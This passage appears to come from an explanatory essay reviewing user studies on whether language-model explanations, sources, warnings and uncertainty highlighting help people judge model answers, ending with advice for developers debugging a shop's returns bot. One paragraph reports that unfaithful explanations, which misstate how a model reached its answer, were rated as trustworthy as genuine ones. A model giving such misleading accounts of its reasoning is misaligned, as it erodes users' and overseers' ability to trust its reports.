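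By the paper's own definition, reasoning and one-sided explanations reduced false trust, because the group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust. The paper states that they increased it compared with the answer alone. A footnote attributes the answer-only group's result to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

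### How firm the differences are

Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, and the paper's 95% intervals extend roughly ten points either way. The interval for the share of wrong answers accepted is 37.2% to 56.8% with arguments for and against, and 44.3% to 63.4% with the full reasoning.

All the significance tests compare the other groups with the one that saw arguments for and against. Two of them support the paper's main claim. In a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems, people who saw only the answer judged less accurately than this group (p = 0.032), and people who saw the one-sided explanation were more likely to accept a wrong answer (p = 0.017). These results are suggestive at best, because the intervals for both differences include zero when the paper compares the raw percentages. For accuracy, the advantage over the answer alone is 7.3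 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0. No test found a difference in how well people judged between those who saw arguments for and against and those who saw the full reasoning.

The paper doesn't test whether showing the reasoning was better than showing the answer alone. If every judgment is treated as independent, the p-value is about 0.03 for the rise in acceptance of right answers and about 0.13 for the wider gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers. Judgments by the same person usually resemble one another, so p-values that account for this would probably be higher. The study can't establish that showing the reasoning helps, but it doesn't support the claim that it harms.

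The result also depends on half of the answers being wrong. Suppose the model were right 90% of the time and people went on accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates. They would then judge 72% of answers correctly with the full reasoning and 66% with arguments for and against, because there would be more right answers for them to reject by mistake. They would do better by accepting every answer, which would be correct 90% of the time. People would presumably notice that the model was good and accept more, so these figures are only a guide to the direction of the effect. A developer choosing between these explanations would need to know how often the application is wrong and how much harm a wrong answer does.

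Participants also said how well they knew each problem. When they thought they might solve it given more time, arguments for and against worked best, with 64.0% of judgments correct compared with 47.4% for the answer alone. When they had no idea how to solve it, 58.9% of judgments were correct with the full reasoning, 56.7% with arguments for and against, and 46.7% with the answer alone. When they said they already knew the answer, the group that saw no explanation did best, at 80.0%. These last groups were small, but it makes sense that people who can check an answer themselves have little need for an explanation.

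People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They called the one-sided explanation helpful in 83.0% of cases and the full reasoning helpful in only 56.5%. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Half of the answers were wrong, so rejecting an answer was often the right decision.

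The paper includes a two-sided explanation for an integral that the model had solved correctly. The arguments against the answer mostly describe errors that someone might have made. For example, the answer would be option B if a certain intermediate result were −1 instead of 1. The intermediate result is 1, so this isn't evidence against the answer, but it does show the reader which step to check, which may be most of what such arguments contribute.

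### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment on ordinary factual questions. They told 308 people that the answers came from a language model called Theta. Each person saw right and wrong answers, with and without explanations and with and without links to sources, in every combination.

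| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without help, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. The changes from row to row are more informative. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, while sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

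If half of the answers are wrong, false trust is 53.8% without an explanation and 51.4% with one. It falls even though people accept more wrong answers, because their acceptance of right answers rises faster. For someone who mainly wants to avoid mistakes, the relevant measure is how many wrong answers people accept, and by that measure the explanation did harm.

Explanations also discouraged people from asking follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came on its own, people said they would ask one 65.3% of the time. When it came with an explanation, this fell to 27.6%, and their confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale.

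Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally and weren't assigned to questions at random, so part of the gap may come from the three questions themselves.

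*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. It used expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between the confidence and the share that are right. If people are 90% sure of a group of answers and 70% of those answers are right, the gap is 20 points. People who read the model's standard explanations had much larger gaps than the model did. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they overestimated the model's accuracy. Since the study compared people with the model, it shows that the explanations failed to prevent overconfidence, but not that they caused it.

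In the other study, *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), people who saw one response at a time rated those with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones, according to Palod and colleagues' summary. We would expect this result if readers can judge only how plausible an explanation is.

### Warnings, highlighting and hidden answers

If explanations make people too willing to accept an answer, changing how the answer appears might make them more careful. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three such changes on 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made sure that half the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

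The ordinary advice consisted of an answer and an explanation. One group also saw a fixed reminder to verify the information. Another saw uncertain words highlighted, in red where a token's log-probability was below −1 (a probability of about 0.37) and in pink where it was between −1 and −0.5 (about 0.37 to 0.61). A third group saw the explanation without the final answer and had to infer the answer from it.

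Bo and colleagues counted only the cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice, to isolate the decision to rely on the model. They then divided the share of good advice that people followed by the share of bad advice that they followed. A ratio of 1 means people followed good and bad advice equally often. The table gives the results for the logic questions.

| Form of the advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Ratio |
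|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three changes reduced overreliance. Highlighting and leaving out the answer also seem to have made people follow good advice less often, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the reminder improved the ratio by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.04), and with this many comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance. None of the changes improved the ratio on the bean jars. Leaving out the final figure in that task made people more likely to ignore bad advice, but it also cut the share who moved toward good advice at all from 91% to 67%, perhaps because following the advice meant doing the last calculation themselves.

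The reminder is free, but the experiment lasted only about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes. Highlighting based on log-probabilities lowered people's ratings of the advice's accuracy and helpfulness without clearly improving their decisions. Log-probabilities can mislead users about where to look, because a model can assign low probability to the wording of a true statement and high probability to a false one.

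People's confidence was little help either. On the logic questions, it rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the model than after a right one.

### Fok and Weld's verification argument

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations often disappoint because they are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify that the answer is correct. A full account of how the system reached the answer doesn't do this by itself. A solved maze is easy to verify because anyone can follow the line to the exit without knowing how the solver found it. In most tasks, Fok and Weld argue, no explanation makes the answer easy to check, so no explanation can help much.

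The experiments were meant to explain why people given a system's advice rarely do better than both the system alone and people alone. On the logic questions, for example, people got 36.0% right on their own and 46.1% with advice that was right half the time. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's, they would have got 62.1%.

Sources let people verify an answer, and the results from Kim and colleagues mostly support the theory. When the answer was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the links may explain only part of the difference. The self-contradicting explanations also fit the theory, because a reader can compare 213 million with 430 million without leaving the page.

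A study of planted errors supports the same conclusion. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. They had inserted a wrong calculation or false premise into some of it, and they asked participants to find the faulty step. The table covers four of the formats.

| Format of the reasoning | People who preferred it overall | Errors reported in sound reasoning | Planted errors located |
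|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its use | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Plain steps were best for checking, but people slightly preferred the format with a plan, which was much worse for checking. The false alarm percentages fit 2 in 26 cases for plain steps and 5 in 24 for subproblems, which are too few to rank the formats. The gap in locating errors is much larger. However, the participants knew they were looking for errors, and the inserted errors were all of a kind that a reader could catch from the text. The lamp bot's reasons would pass such a check because every step is true and the fault is a missing rule about outlet lamps.

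The results from Palod and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the theory. They chose problems whose answers participants couldn't verify, and explanations still seemed to help a little. Participants may have been able to verify parts of an explanation, such as a line of algebra, without being able to solve the problem. The improvement may also be due to chance. Either way, the results are consistent with a weaker form of the theory, in which explanations help in proportion to how much a person can check.

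The theory doesn't account for whether people bother to check. In the experiment with sources, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Those who opened one spent about twice as long on the question, and even then they accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) made verification much easier and got a similar result. Its interface splits a model's answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims. It matches the two sets, then marks claims that the papers don't support and claims from the papers that the answer omits. Twenty-six researchers used it to edit a language model's text, and did a similar task with ordinary citations. They trusted the model less with the interface, but didn't change its text any more than they did with ordinary citations. They were short of time, and some found the screen cluttered. The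 study measured reliance by counting changed characters, which is a rough measure because correcting one false number takes little typing. Still, the study suggests that doubting a text doesn't lead people to correct it when checking is tiring.

So the argument also requires that the person can use the explanation to check the answer, and that checking takes little enough effort that they actually do it. The reminder to verify may have worked on the logic questions because following it took so little effort.

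In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 20 volunteers 12 questions about trust between members of a network, which the volunteers had to estimate from other members' ratings. The volunteers answered with and without explanations from a language model, and the paper reported that the explanations raised accuracy by 28.97% and confidence by 24.73%. This suggests that an explanation can help people with an unfamiliar task. However, the experiment didn't measure trust in the model, and the two percentages don't separate right explanations from wrong ones, so they don't show whether people would notice when the model was wrong.

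### From end users to developers

A developer investigating a failure usually already knows that the completion is wrong. They have to decide whether to accept an explanation of the cause, such as the claim that the returns policy led the lamp bot to say yes. None of these experiments measured that decision. The closest evidence is that people asked fewer follow-up questions when a wrong answer came with reasons. A developer who finds an explanation satisfying may likewise stop before running the test that would refute it, though these experiments don't show that developers do this.

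Developers can guard against wrong explanations better than end users can, because they can easily test a claimed cause by editing the prompt and rerunning it. By the verification argument, explanations should therefore be more useful to developers than to end users. This applies only when the explanation identifies something the developer can change, unlike an explanation such as "the model misunderstood the context."

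Rerunning the model helps much less in deciding whether an answer is right. If the lamp bot accepted the return of an outlet lamp in all 20 runs, the developer would know that the behavior is stable, but would need the shop's actual rules to know that it is a mistake. A developer has no such reference when reviewing hundreds of replies on a subject they don't know well, or a long report from an agent, and is then in much the same position as an end user. The hurried researchers who distrusted the text and left it alone are probably the best guide to how developers will behave in those cases.

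A developer can use measures of trust calibration in their own debugging. Before each test, they write down whether they believe the model's explanation of the failure, and they also test the explanations they don't believe. Suppose they believe 15 of 25 explanations, and the tests support 9 of those 15 and 2 of the other 10. They have accepted 9 of the 11 supported explanations and 6 of the 14 unsupported ones. Their false trust is 40%, because 6 of the 15 explanations they believed were unsupported. A developer with that record should keep testing every explanation, however sensible it sounds.

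The developer could also ask a model to argue for and against a suspected cause. The model would give the best evidence that the customer's "I assume" produced the yes, the best evidence that it didn't, and an edit that should give different results depending on which is true. Palod and colleagues tested the format on answers to exam problems, so we can only guess whether it helps with diagnosis, but it takes only one extra call.

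The findings apply most directly to what the developer's own users see. If the lamp bot gives customers its reasons, more of them will probably believe it, including those with outlet lamps. A link to the page on outlet sales would let them check, but most customers won't open it. The developer could instead have the application look up whether the lamp is an outlet item and state the rule for outlet sales in the reply, where the customer can compare it with the answer.
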